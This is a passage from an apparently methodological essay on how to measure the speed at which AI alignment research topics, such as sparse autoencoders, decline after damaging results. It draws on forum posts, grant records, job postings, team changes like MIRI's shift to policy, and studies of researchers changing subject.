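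Weighting posts by votes is riskier. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, which questions an assumption behind much SAE work, received about an eighth of all points in the peak quarter, more than any other post. Google DeepMind's negative results received a fifth of the points in the first quarter of 2025. A weighted series would count both as enthusiasm for SAEs. Many voters also do no research, and older posts have had longer to collect votes. Comments are even harder to interpret, since a long thread can mean excitement, confusion or an argument between two people.

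### Changes in the forums themselves

Finally, the analyst should divide the topic's posts by all AI posts from the same period. As with papers, a surge in the total can shrink a topic's share even when its own count is steady. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), by a member of LessWrong's team, describes such a surge. No main subject had accounted for more than 30% of posts in 2021, but AI posts rose sharply around April 2022 while most other subjects stayed level. Its suggested causes include new AI systems, programmes bringing people into safety research, and two alarming essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk.

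In many of the new posts, people were working out what they thought about AI risk. Using only research posts as the denominator would exclude these. Alignment Forum posts are a convenient substitute for research posts, though the forum is selective and its standards may change.

Moderation can also change the counts. LessWrong introduced a policy on AI writing after a rise in posts that seemed to be written by language models. First-time writers may not submit any AI text, and established users who submit it must add significant value of their own. The policy was online by 27 March 2025, one day after Google DeepMind's post. If moderators then rejected more posts by newcomers, that could explain some of the later fall in SAE posts.

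LessWrong later extended automatic rejection to established users whose posts score too high on an AI-text detector, and lowered the score that triggers rejection for everyone. The rejections are still recorded. In *A letter to the editor*, a new member describes reading moderators' comments on rejected posts and finding that many were rejected as suspected AI writing. An analyst could count the rejected SAE posts and check whether including them changes the trend.

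But a detector can't correct for all AI help. In the comments on the newer policy, someone who lists *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* among their own posts described dictating a rough draft, having Google's Gemini rewrite it in their style, and editing the result. They said AI assistance was substantial in several of their widely read posts. A moderator replied that the detector would not have flagged the ones they linked. If drafting this way halves the time needed to write a post, the number of posts can rise with no additional research behind it.

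Researchers may also move their writing elsewhere. Posts under the SAE tag fell from 105 in 2024 to 42 in 2025, while mechanistic interpretability papers at five large conferences nearly quadrupled. The conference figures cover a broader subject and reflect earlier work, so they could have risen even if many people had given up on SAEs. Or SAE researchers may have begun sending their work to conferences instead of posting it. To find out, an analyst could look up what each person who posted about SAEs in 2024 published next, on the forums or anywhere else.

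## What do grants, job postings and team changes reveal?

Grants, job postings and team changes record some of the decisions about money and staff that lead to papers and posts. They reflect research effort more directly than papers do, because each involves somebody's salary or working time. But there are far fewer of them, and a single grant can have half a dozen dates. An analyst who picks the wrong date can misjudge the speed of a response by a year or more.

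### One grant, several dates

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million in 2025, compared with $60 million from the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation, Good Ventures, publishes its own records of some of the same grants.

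One of these grants went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment since about 2003. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives an award date of February 2020 and an amount of $6,243,750. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020), dated 10 April, gives $7,703,750 for the same grant. MIRI (2020) announced the grant on 27 April and explained that the extra $1.46 million came through a new partnership with Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership, and other funders supplied the money. Merging the two databases without checking for duplicates would count this grant as two, worth $13.9 million in total.

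The award date is the best date in a grant record for telling when the funder made its decision. But the grant to MIRI covered two years, so the record can't show whether Open Philanthropy changed its mind during that time. The stated purpose was "general support", so MIRI could spend the money on any line of research. A grant also doesn't prove that the funder believes in a particular research agenda. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* describes a three-year grant of $3.75 million, which the funder made a year after it had been unconvinced by MIRI's approach.

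Project grants are easier to assign to a topic, but sometimes only slightly. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work* gives a single figure of $737,000 over two years for research, course materials and a mentorship programme.

Long grants also delay the effect of a funder's change of mind. Suppose a funder has 24 two-year grants running on a topic and starts a new one each month as an old one ends. If a damaging result persuades it to stop making new grants, new awards drop to zero at once, but the number of grants in progress falls by only one a month, so it takes a year to halve. The half-adjustment time is therefore zero for the funder's decisions and 12 months for the research it funds, or 18 months if the grants last three years. Both lengths occur in practice. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our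 Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a safety research group, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. An analyst should use new awards to date a funder's change of mind and grants in progress to estimate research effort.

### What the public databases leave out

According to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, Coefficient Giving usually publishes an entry within a few months of the grant, but sometimes waits for the recipient to announce it first. It combines some similar grants into one entry and, in rare cases, publishes nothing, for instance to protect a recipient's safety or privacy.

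This delay can create a false decline at the end of any series. If every entry appeared three months after its award, a copy of the database downloaded today would show no grants on any topic for the last three months. The remedy is to save a copy every month, record when each entry first appears, and ignore the latest months until their entries have had time to appear.

Coefficient Giving's total funding has grown so fast that shares of it are again hard to interpret. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In 2026 it approved a single grant of $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, which is nearly as much as it committed across the whole portfolio in 2024. It has also shortened its investigations, and approved one $10 million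 grant 12 days after the first conversation. It might therefore respond faster to a result in 2026 than it did to a similar one in 2024 simply because its grant process is faster.

Counting grants instead of dollars keeps very large grants from dominating the series, but gives small funders too much weight. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists 226 grants worth about $400 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, and 234 grants worth about $6 million from Manifund, an open funding platform. Manifund would account for just over half of the grants in a combined count but about 1.5% of the money, so it is better to keep the two series separate. Manifund's series is probably more useful for timing, because Manifund makes everything public and can fund a project within days.

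The Long-Term Future Fund would also be useful for timing. It specialises in grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects, who can often change subject without consulting an employer. In April 2020 it planned to publish its reasons for a round of grants, including $100,000 for MIRI, within a couple of weeks. By 2026, though, the fund had not posted a payout report in a long time, according to the bulletin's compiler. An analyst should treat that period as missing data, because recording it as zero grants would suggest a sudden loss of interest in every topic the fund used to support.

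Government databases are often more complete. The US National Science Foundation's public award search gives each grant's start date, expected end date, amount and abstract, so grants are fairly easy to code by topic. However, the abstract describes what the researchers proposed, and they may do something else after a damaging result. The foundation typically takes about six months to review a proposal, so the idea behind a grant is usually at least that old by the start date.

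### What a funder asks for and what it pays for

A call for proposals can show a change in a funder's priorities before it awards any money. In 2021 Open Philanthropy asked for alignment projects that work with deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The call went through these stages:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| August 2021 | Draft call, with the topics nearly settled |
| 28 October 2021 | Final call |
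| 10 January 2022 | Deadline for proposals |
| Late March 2022 | Planned date for final decisions |
| April 2022 | Award date in the database |
| Spring 2024 | Approximate end of two-year projects |

Open Philanthropy was already unlikely to add or remove research directions when it asked for comments on its draft request for proposals. The final version, collected in *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (2021), came out about ten weeks later. A damaging result published in September 2021 would probably have been too late to change the list of directions, and projects chosen from that list could have continued for up to two and a half years after the result. Beckstead and Bergal wrote in their introduction to the request that the funder would not renew these grants, though it might invite good researchers to apply for larger ones. Non-renewal, usually a sign that a funder has changed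 its mind, would therefore not be evidence of that here.

The call had four research directions, and the database sorts the recipients by the same four, so the two can be compared. It is less clear which version of the database to use. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* originally listed a total of $14.5 million, which Open Philanthropy raised to $15.7 million in March 2024. Good Ventures' version, updated in May 2025, lists $16.6 million.

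| Recipients listed under | Original version | March 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Measuring and forecasting risks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Techniques for enhancing human feedback | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Truthful and honest AI | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Other | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 23 | 24 |

Some of the recipients change between versions of the list, although their number barely does. Four people on the original list, all without a listed institution, are missing from the March 2024 version, which adds three academics. The latest version adds a fourth. The records include no reasons for these changes. The award date is still April 2022, so someone who downloaded only the latest version could overstate that month's funding by $2.1 million and would miss the changes in recipients.

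Only two recipients worked on measuring and forecasting risks, although it was one of the call's four directions. The funder might have cared less about it than the call implied, or received few good proposals. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many applications each direction received.

By 2025 the requests had become much more specific. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* offered about $40 million across 21 research areas, starred eight favourites and set a high bar for three others. One unstarred area was finding a model's internal features, "with a focus on diversifying beyond sparse autoencoders", which the call described as the most widely studied approach. A starred area was using a model's internals for realistic tasks, where the funder thought interpretability had so far had limited success.

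The funder almost certainly chose the topics in this call before Google DeepMind's team posted its negative results, because applications closed on 15 April 2025, only 20 days after the post. The funder may have known of earlier disappointing results, or it may just have thought that too many people were using one method. It also acknowledges in the call a bias toward areas its grant evaluators knew well, so a change of evaluators could change the list of topics without any new evidence about a method.

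A university announced two awards from that call in September 2025, in a notice reprinted by Granted AI, a grant-search site. The funder expected typical projects to last between six months and two years, so some could run well into 2027 even if its opinion of their subjects changes.

### Vacancies

A job posting shows effort that an employer plans to add. By the time it appears, the employer has usually approved a salary and described the work. The new employee's first paper may be more than a year away, after recruitment, a notice period and the research itself, so job postings should be an early indicator.

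No published study seems to have counted AI safety vacancies by research topic. The obvious source is the job board of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. An analyst could collect old copies of the board and of employers' careers pages from a web archive, then record each vacancy's employer, title, full text, and the dates of the first and last copies that show it. Archives save pages irregularly, so a vacancy that is missing from a copy made on 1 March but present in the next, made on 20 May, could have opened at any time in those 80 days.

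The board's staff also choose which jobs to list. If they stopped listing one large company's vacancies, every topic that company works on would seem to shrink. Comparing the board with the careers pages of a fixed group of employers would show whether this had happened.

Topic coding should use the full job description, because titles are often uninformative. A "research scientist, interpretability" might train SAEs one year and linear probes the next. Even the full description may not specify the work, since many employers deliberately keep it general so that they can decide later. Other advertisements, such as Coefficient Giving's general expression-of-interest form, stay open permanently and so can't show when plans changed. One advertisement can also lead to several hires or none.

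Internal transfers are a bigger problem because they need no public advertisement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team could lower the priority of SAEs by giving its existing researchers different projects. A team that has just lost confidence in a method may even keep recruiting under the same job title, because it needs people for its next projects.

Job postings also provide little data. By the earlier formula for paper counts, detecting a halving in a topic that averages one vacancy a month would require about 47 months of data on each side of an event. Even one a month may be optimistic, since few advertisements are likely to name a specific method. Comparing successive advertisements from the same team is more promising. If a team's 2024 advertisement asks for experience with SAEs and its 2026 advertisement for the same job asks for probes instead, that is good evidence of a change,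 even though the number of vacancies is the same.

Hiring can also be a poor guide to how well the research is going. At the end of 2017, MIRI set out to hire about ten research staff over two years. MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight, with a ninth due to start in February 2020. A year after that report, MIRI announced that its main project had largely failed.

### Following people

Announcements can date a change in a team to the day, although the decision was usually made earlier. They tend to cover leaders and whole groups, and the people who write them choose which reasons to give. Archived staff pages also cover junior people, but organisations may take months to update them, and a job title such as "researcher" doesn't show what someone works on.

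An analyst could use author lists to find everyone who published on a topic in the two years before a damaging result, then record the subject and employer on each person's later papers. This separates people who moved to another subject from people who took the same subject to a new employer.

A gap in someone's publications is slow to show that they have left a topic, because at first they look the same as a researcher who is between papers. If someone still working on a topic publishes on it twice a year on average, at random times, the chance that they publish nothing on it in the next six months is e^(−1), or 37%. The chance is 14% over a year and 5% over 18 months. A paper on a different subject is better evidence of a move, though many researchers work on two subjects at once.

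Authorship also exaggerates some people's involvement. Company researchers often appear on papers led by people elsewhere, as the conference counts suggested, and a supervisor named on ten papers spends much less time on them than the ten first authors do. The affiliation on a paper may be where the author did the work rather than where they work now. Shared names and name changes cause further errors, so it helps to check a sample against personal websites.

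### MIRI after its main research failed

MIRI was unusually frank about its own failure. In 2017 it began looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than systems trained by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train modern neural networks. It kept most of this work private. In December 2019 it reported that its research staff was still growing, and described its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. The $7.7 million grant came two months later, and in April 2020 MIRI wrote that it was unexpectedly well placed to expand the research team.

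In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), executive director Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was unsure whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the problem or the theory itself. He also thought the work was going too slowly given how soon advanced AI might arrive, so the decision depended on when he expected advanced AI as well as on the results.

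Some of the researchers were already leaving, some were trying to rescue the project, and others were exploring something else. The onset lag for staff was therefore zero or negative when measured from the December 2020 statement, and at most a year when measured from the disappointment of December 2019.

MIRI's finances show almost none of this. It expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 and between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021. Its two-year grant still had about a year to run, and another funder had just awarded MIRI $563,000.

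Papers would also have been misleading, because someone who counted them could have concluded that nothing had gone wrong. MIRI's public work in 2020 included Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of describing an agent and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where none of the available hypotheses may be true. Both came from programmes that ran alongside the failed one, and MIRI warned that its public research was not representative of its research as a whole.

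In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It now wanted an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. The announcement came 37 months after the statement about its failed research, but MIRI had started responding much earlier. It had already cut back the failed work by the end of 2020, and it spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans while supporting some of the old research on a smaller scale. The new strategy dates from 2023.

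Many of MIRI's reasons for turning to policy were new. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and the public and policymakers had become more willing to discuss extinction. MIRI's leaders had lost hope in technical solutions and become somewhat more hopeful about communication. The failed project presumably contributed to the loss of hope, but if the public had stayed uninterested, MIRI might well have started another technical programme. The 2020 failure therefore explains why MIRI stopped one kind of research much better than it explains why MIRI turned to policy.

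Carrying out the change took longer still. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) was its first since July 2022. A member of MIRI's communications team later wrote that the organisation still did some alignment research, "though much less than before", and that 2024 looked quiet from outside largely because MIRI was making the shift. Lack of money probably wasn't the cause, since MIRI had just over two years of reserves in December 2024 (MIRI, 2024). The 2025 headcount lists MIRI as a technical organisation that closed in 2024 and as an advocacy group that began the same year, but its main project had ended about four years earlier and some of its research continued after 2024.

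### OpenAI's Superalignment team

A team can also disappear without a damaging result. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both leaders left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, but he did not blame the team's research methods.

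In a dataset of teams, this would look like a whole research group disappearing within a month, even though the research continued. A response to a damaging result is unlikely to be that fast. Leike joined Anthropic later that month to work on similar problems. In June OpenAI published a paper on training very large SAEs, with both former leaders among the authors. Someone counting papers by date and affiliation would conclude that the team was still working on SAEs after its leaders had left.

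Alignment work at OpenAI may still have shrunk, and the people who remained may have had to change subject. An analyst could check by comparing what each former team member published in the year before May 2024 and in the 18 months after. If most kept their subject but changed employer, effort moved between companies and the research lines lost little of it. If most stayed at OpenAI but changed subject, the research lines lost effort because of a decision about resources rather than a damaging result.

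| Record | What it observes | Likely delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Money that a funder commits to future work | A few months from award to public entry; up to two or three years before a refusal to renew | Long awards and general support hide changes of subject |
| Job postings | Effort that an employer plans to add | Weeks or months after the employer decides to hire | Existing staff can change subject without a vacancy |
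| Team changes | People joining, leaving or changing subject | Days for an announcement; a year or more for author lists | Disputes and reorganisations can look like responses to research results |

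## How quickly can researchers change subject?

Even if every researcher accepted a damaging result on the day it appeared, they would take time to change subject. People have half-finished papers that make more sense to complete than to abandon. A doctoral student three years into a thesis can't easily start again, and a grant may commit its holder to the topic for another two years. New methods require new skills and tools, and a well-known researcher who changes subject loses some standing. A field that took a year to move may therefore have reacted about as fast as it could. Studies of other sciences have measured some of these effects, but mostly in citations or money and seldom in months.

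### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured how far researchers move from their earlier work and what happens to its impact. They compared the journals that a paper cites with the journals its author had cited over the previous three years. If **a** and **b** are lists of how often each journal appears in the old and new work, the size of the pivot is

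1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

A researcher's pivot is 0 if they cite the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if they cite none of the same journals. Someone who used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites A and C equally has a pivot of 0.5.

The study covered nearly 26 million papers from 1970 to 2020 and nearly two million patents. It counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. About 7% of the papers with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with about 2% of those with the largest. This pivot penalty appeared in almost every field and grew over the five decades.

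People who make large moves may differ from those who stay, so Hill and colleagues also looked at events that researchers hadn't chosen. One was the retraction of a paper the researchers had relied on, which is fairly close to a damaging result. These researchers then moved further than comparable colleagues, and the impact of their work fell. Another was COVID-19, which scientists from many fields turned to within months, often moving unusually far. Papers on COVID-19 were cited heavily, but those by scientists who had moved furthest did worse than those by scientists from nearby subjects. So researchers can start a large move quickly when a subject is urgent, but the penalty for moving far remains.

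*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants to doctoral programmes already face part of the penalty for changing discipline, before they have a reputation to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage, although the evidence is only suggestive. Those who changed discipline and enrolled were also less likely to graduate.

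### When staying put is costly

The rise of deep learning shows the opposite risk. In late 2012 a neural network called AlexNet recognised images far better than earlier methods, and machine learning began to reorganise around such networks. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS in the decade before AlexNet. A language model scored, from 0 to 100, how similar each researcher's new papers were to their earlier ones.

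Researchers who had been successful or worked in established teams adapted more slowly. After 2012, a researcher's papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations for every 10-point increase in similarity to their earlier work. But the same increase was associated with about 0.3 more papers a year.

The two studies measure different things, so this finding may not contradict the pivot penalty. Bao and colleagues counted only papers accepted at two leading conferences, so a researcher who changed subject and had every paper rejected would not lower the average impact of those who moved. Deep learning was also an unusually good field to move into. A damaging result may give researchers reason to leave a topic without giving them a comparable one to move to.

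The field also moved gradually. ICLR, a deep learning conference, began in 2013, and the subjects of papers at ICML and NeurIPS converged with its own over the following decade. Bao and colleagues also describe research suggesting that funders adapt more slowly than conferences and journals, because their review panels and grant cycles take longer. A researcher could therefore find that paper reviewers welcome a new subject while funders still prefer the old one.

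### How much money does a change of direction take?

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to draw scientists to a different topic. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly lets applicants choose what to study, but it sometimes sets aside money for specified subjects and calls for applications. Myers measured how similar each call was to each scientist's previous publications, then modelled who applied, allowing for the money available and the expected competition. Because the model uses applications, it includes scientists who were willing to move but never got the grant.

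The NIH would have to offer about four times as much expected funding to keep a scientist equally willing to apply when similarity falls by one standard deviation. The abstract of an earlier version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is a fairly small change of subject. In an example from Myers's appendix, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a close next project. Testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys, would be about one standard deviation further away, and the scientist would need the fourfold increase to find the two projects equally attractive. Switching is hard partly because of equipment, since a single piece often costs more than $100,000, and partly because of knowledge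 and personal interest.

The estimate probably overstates how much money a field would need to move researchers after a damaging result. The scientists in this study could stay with a subject that was as promising as before, whereas a damaging result makes staying less attractive. NIH staff also said they used these calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, which tend to be subjects scientists like less. If so, some of the money compensated scientists for working on a less appealing subject as well as for switching.

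Researchers who change subject may not stay with the new one, either. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019), a summary of the earlier version, reports that many researchers returned to their main interests once the award ended. A new grant title after a damaging result would therefore be weak evidence of a permanent move.

### What happens when a leader disappears

If a few people set a field's direction, the field might change subject as soon as they do. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied an extreme case, the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had survived.

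After a star died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Both effects grew over time, and after about five years the additional papers fully offset the missing ones. The newcomers mostly came from other subfields. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be among the most cited.

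The stars had rarely blocked outsiders directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH funding panel and three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging an eminent scientist was enough to discourage outsiders, especially since the effect was concentrated in subfields that had lost the most accomplished stars.

The large fall among collaborators suggests that some research lines depend on their leaders. Outsiders wouldn't necessarily arrive if an alignment leader gave up on a method, because a leader who leaves over bad results signals to everyone that the topic isn't promising, while a death gives no information about that. Azoulay and colleagues also caution against applying their results to fields structured differently from the life sciences.

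The evidence doesn't support attributing slow change simply to older scientists. Azoulay and colleagues note that tests have mostly found little support for the claim that established scientists accept major new ideas more slowly. Research cited by Bao and colleagues found that senior geologists accepted plate tectonics faster than their juniors did. In the deep learning study, the slower researchers stood out for their past success and established teams, which are not the same as age.

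### What would count as fast in alignment?

In the earlier invented example, the half-adjustment time for papers was seven and a half months even though everyone responded overnight. Less than a year would therefore be fast, and one to two years would be unsurprising given two-year grants and doctoral projects. Beyond about three years, unfinished work would explain little of the delay. These thresholds are rough judgements, since no study has measured the usual half-adjustment time for small research topics.

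Alignment is plausibly near the fast end, partly because many projects are short. MATS, a training fellowship, ran its autumn 2026 cohort for about ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, and is moving from two cohorts a year to three. A mentor who loses confidence in a method can offer the next cohort something else within months. But applications for the autumn cohort closed on 7 June, nearly four months before it started, and MATS's *Summer 2026* page describes funded extensions of 6 to 12 months, so a fellow who continues can spend more than a year on a subject that a mentor chose before the fellowship began.

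Skills also transfer between some methods. A researcher who trains SAEs already knows how to collect a model's activations, which is most of the work of training a linear probe. The two kinds of paper also tend to cite the same conferences, so the journal-based measure would record almost no pivot. Moving from SAEs to the mathematical theory of agents would be much harder. The findings on the pivot penalty and NIH calls support the idea that short moves are easier, but nobody seems to have measured these distances within alignment.

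Broad experience may also help researchers change subject. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) finds that, among 2,094 high-energy physicists, those with more varied knowledge and contacts changed their research more between 2000 and 2019. AI tools may be making moves easier too. In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026), the average pivot among senior authors rose from 0.223 in 2022 to 0.256 in 2025, while that of junior authors stayed about the same. The rise coincided with the spread of language models, but other changes in those years could also explain it.

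Funding could help or hinder a move, since some alignment researchers have small individual grants and others depend on project grants that last two or three years.

A few influential mentors could slow down or speed up changes of subject in alignment research. Fellows usually work on their mentor's agenda, so one mentor's decision affects several people. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had 63 scholars and 20 mentors, and 52% of the scholars' presentations featured interpretability. By summer 2026, it had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors per cohort. The average fell from about three fellows per mentor to just over one, which should make the programme less dependent on any one person's opinion. But a few mentors may still have many fellows, and mentors may follow one another in choosing subjects.

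Shared tools probably slow moves away from a method. Once researchers have published software and collections of trained SAEs, another SAE project takes less work than it used to, even if its expected value has fallen. No study appears to have tested how much this matters in alignment. Researchers can also reuse some of the software for other methods, which would make switching easier.

### Switching and entry

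These obstacles affect only people who already work on a topic. Newcomers have no unfinished papers on it, so they can respond to a damaging result by choosing something else. In a growing field, this can substantially reduce the topic's share of research effort even if nobody switches.

Suppose a field has 600 researchers and 120 of them, or 20%, work on one method. The field grows by 20% a year, close to the estimate for technical AI safety, and nobody leaves it. A damaging result then appears. The method's share depends on who responds:

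| | At the result | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches, but no newcomers choose the method | 20.0% | 16.7% | 13.9% | 11.6% |
| Half switch in the first year, but newcomers choose as before | 20.0% | 11.7% | 13.1% | 14.2% |
| Half switch and no newcomers choose the method | 20.0% | 8.3% | 6.9% | 5.8% |

In the first row, 120 people work on the method after three years, the same number as before. The method's share would halve in 3.8 years without anyone changing their mind. In the second row, 60 people leave, but newcomers who ignore the result gradually rebuild the share. After three years, the share is lower in the first row, even though people switched only in the second.

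An analyst who can identify individual authors can separate the two effects. Let *s*₀ and *s*₁ be the method's share in two successive years, and *e* the fraction of the second year's researchers who are new to the field. If *c* is the method's share among continuing researchers in the second year, and *n* its share among newcomers, then

s₁ − s₀ = (1 − e)(c − s₀) + e(n − s₀).

The first term is the contribution of switching, and the second is the contribution of entry. When the field grows by 20%, newcomers make up one-sixth of it, so in the first row *e* is 1/6, *c* is 20% and *n* is zero. Switching contributes nothing and entry contributes −3.3 percentage points. If people also leave the field, the first term includes the effect of their departures, which the analyst has to count separately.

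*The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) provides a model for this. It examines established language-processing researchers who moved away from the field's main conferences, and separately traces where newcomers published their first three papers on the subject. It also shows why narrow categories matter. When subjects were grouped by a database's broad subfields, both those who moved and those who stayed seemed to keep almost the same mix, but finer clusters showed that those who moved had clearly changed subject more.

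The analyst must also decide what "new" means. Most of the outsiders who entered subfields after a star scientist's death were experienced scientists from elsewhere, and only about 1% of the related papers came from authors publishing for the first time. An experienced robustness researcher who takes up interpretability is new to that subfield but not to AI safety, and so can be counted as either an entrant or a switcher.

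Newcomers can reduce a topic's share of researchers only so fast, which helps in checking claims about speed. If the field grows by 20% in a year and nobody leaves, newcomers can reduce the topic's share by at most one-sixth. A larger fall means that existing researchers switched topics or left. The limit is much weaker for papers, because the number of safety papers at the three main conferences doubled between 2024 and 2025. If newcomers wrote all the additional papers and avoided a topic, its share of papers would have halved even if existing researchers published as much on it as before.

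## How can the effect of the result be separated from other changes?

A topic can shrink after a damaging result for other reasons. The effect of the result is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the result. Nobody can observe the latter, so an analyst has to estimate it from the topic's own history, from similar topics, or from what researchers say about their decisions. Any of these estimates can be wrong by more than the effect itself, especially in 2025 and 2026, when AI tools changed how many papers one researcher could write.

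Research on social priming, the study of how subtle cues affect behaviour, declined rapidly after many of its findings failed to replicate, according to a *Nature* story that Clancy cites. Clancy found no peer-reviewed study of the decline, and nobody seems to have tested how much of it the failed replications caused. Psychologists were also starting to demand larger samples in those years, which would have made small priming experiments harder to publish even if the earlier ones had replicated.

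### Changes that imitate or hide a response

General growth in a field can hide a response to a damaging result. Dividing a topic's preprint count by the field's total corrects for this only if the total covers the right field. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, the main preprint server for machine learning, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions to its artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over the same period (Avasthi, 2026). If a topic's preprints tripled in that time, its share of all arXiv submissions would have risen by about half, while its share of the category would have fallen by at least half.

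New models can draw researchers away from a topic even when nothing is wrong with it. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked 13,388 AI preprints selected by readers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In mid-2024, about a quarter of the reinforcement learning papers mentioned learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements supply the reward. By early 2025, about 65% mentioned GRPO, an algorithm used to train models to reason, and human feedback had become a less common topic. If someone had published a damaging result about human feedback in late 2024, anyone making a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole shift to that result.

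New capabilities can also hide a response. Suppose better language models make it easy to write descriptions of thousands of SAE features. Some people who would have stopped working on SAEs may then continue, and the damaging result will seem to have had less effect than it did.

Funding and company strategy can bias the estimate in either direction. When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, for example, an analyst studying one of the team's topics might have attributed the drop in work to a research result. But an analyst shouldn't adjust for every change in funding. If a funder drops a method because of the result, the lost money is part of the effect, and adjusting for it would remove some of what the analyst wants to measure. Only decisions that the funder would have made anyway are confounds. Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for alternatives to SAEs is probably one, since the funder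 almost certainly decided on it before Google DeepMind's team posted its negative results.

When several negative results appear within a few months, an analyst who studies only one of them will attribute their combined effect to that one. A result takes about a year to affect which papers are published, so the effects of results from January, April and July overlap almost completely. If the results concern different uses of a method, such as using SAEs to steer models and to detect harmful requests, an analyst could check whether papers on each use declined after the results about that use. But with only a few papers a month on each use, measuring the combined effect from the date of the first result is usually more realistic.

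### People who knew early

The effect can look too small if insiders respond before the result is published. Suppose a topic would have stayed at 20 papers a month without the result. The people who found the problem leave before they publish it, which lowers output to 18, and after publication it falls to 15. The result reduced output by 25%, but comparing output just before and after publication shows a fall of only 17%. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) shows that the error in such a comparison is exactly the anticipation effect, which here is two papers a month. Extending the downward trend from before publication would make the error larger, because the analyst would mistake the early response for a decline that would have happened anyway.

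Ideally, the baseline ends before anyone knew about the problem, but often nobody outside the team knows when that was. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) points out that a gap that opens before the event may reflect anticipation, an unrelated difference in trend, or both. The paper sets a limit on how large the anticipation could have been, then works out which effects remain possible. For a research topic, author lists could supply the limit. If the groups that knew early wrote 10% of the topic's papers, their departure can explain an early fall of at most 10%.

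### Topics that were about to fall anyway

Critics tend to choose popular targets. The physics journal *Physical Review Letters* publishes short comments that criticise earlier papers. *In science "there is no bad publicity"* (2012) found that only 3% of the journal's papers had received one, but the five most cited of these were all among the journal's 16 most cited papers. *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 3,000 critical letters and found a weaker tendency overall. The average criticised paper ranked at about the 68th percentile for early citations in one multidisciplinary journal and the 54th in *Physical Review Letters*.

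These studies concern papers, but the same is probably true of methods, because few people would spend months testing a method that nobody uses. A damaging result is therefore likely to arrive near a topic's peak. Singh and colleagues describe fields as passing through creation, adoption, a peak, early decay and late decay. A result that arrives at the peak will be followed by a decline even if everyone ignores it, so comparing effort before and after it will exaggerate its effect.

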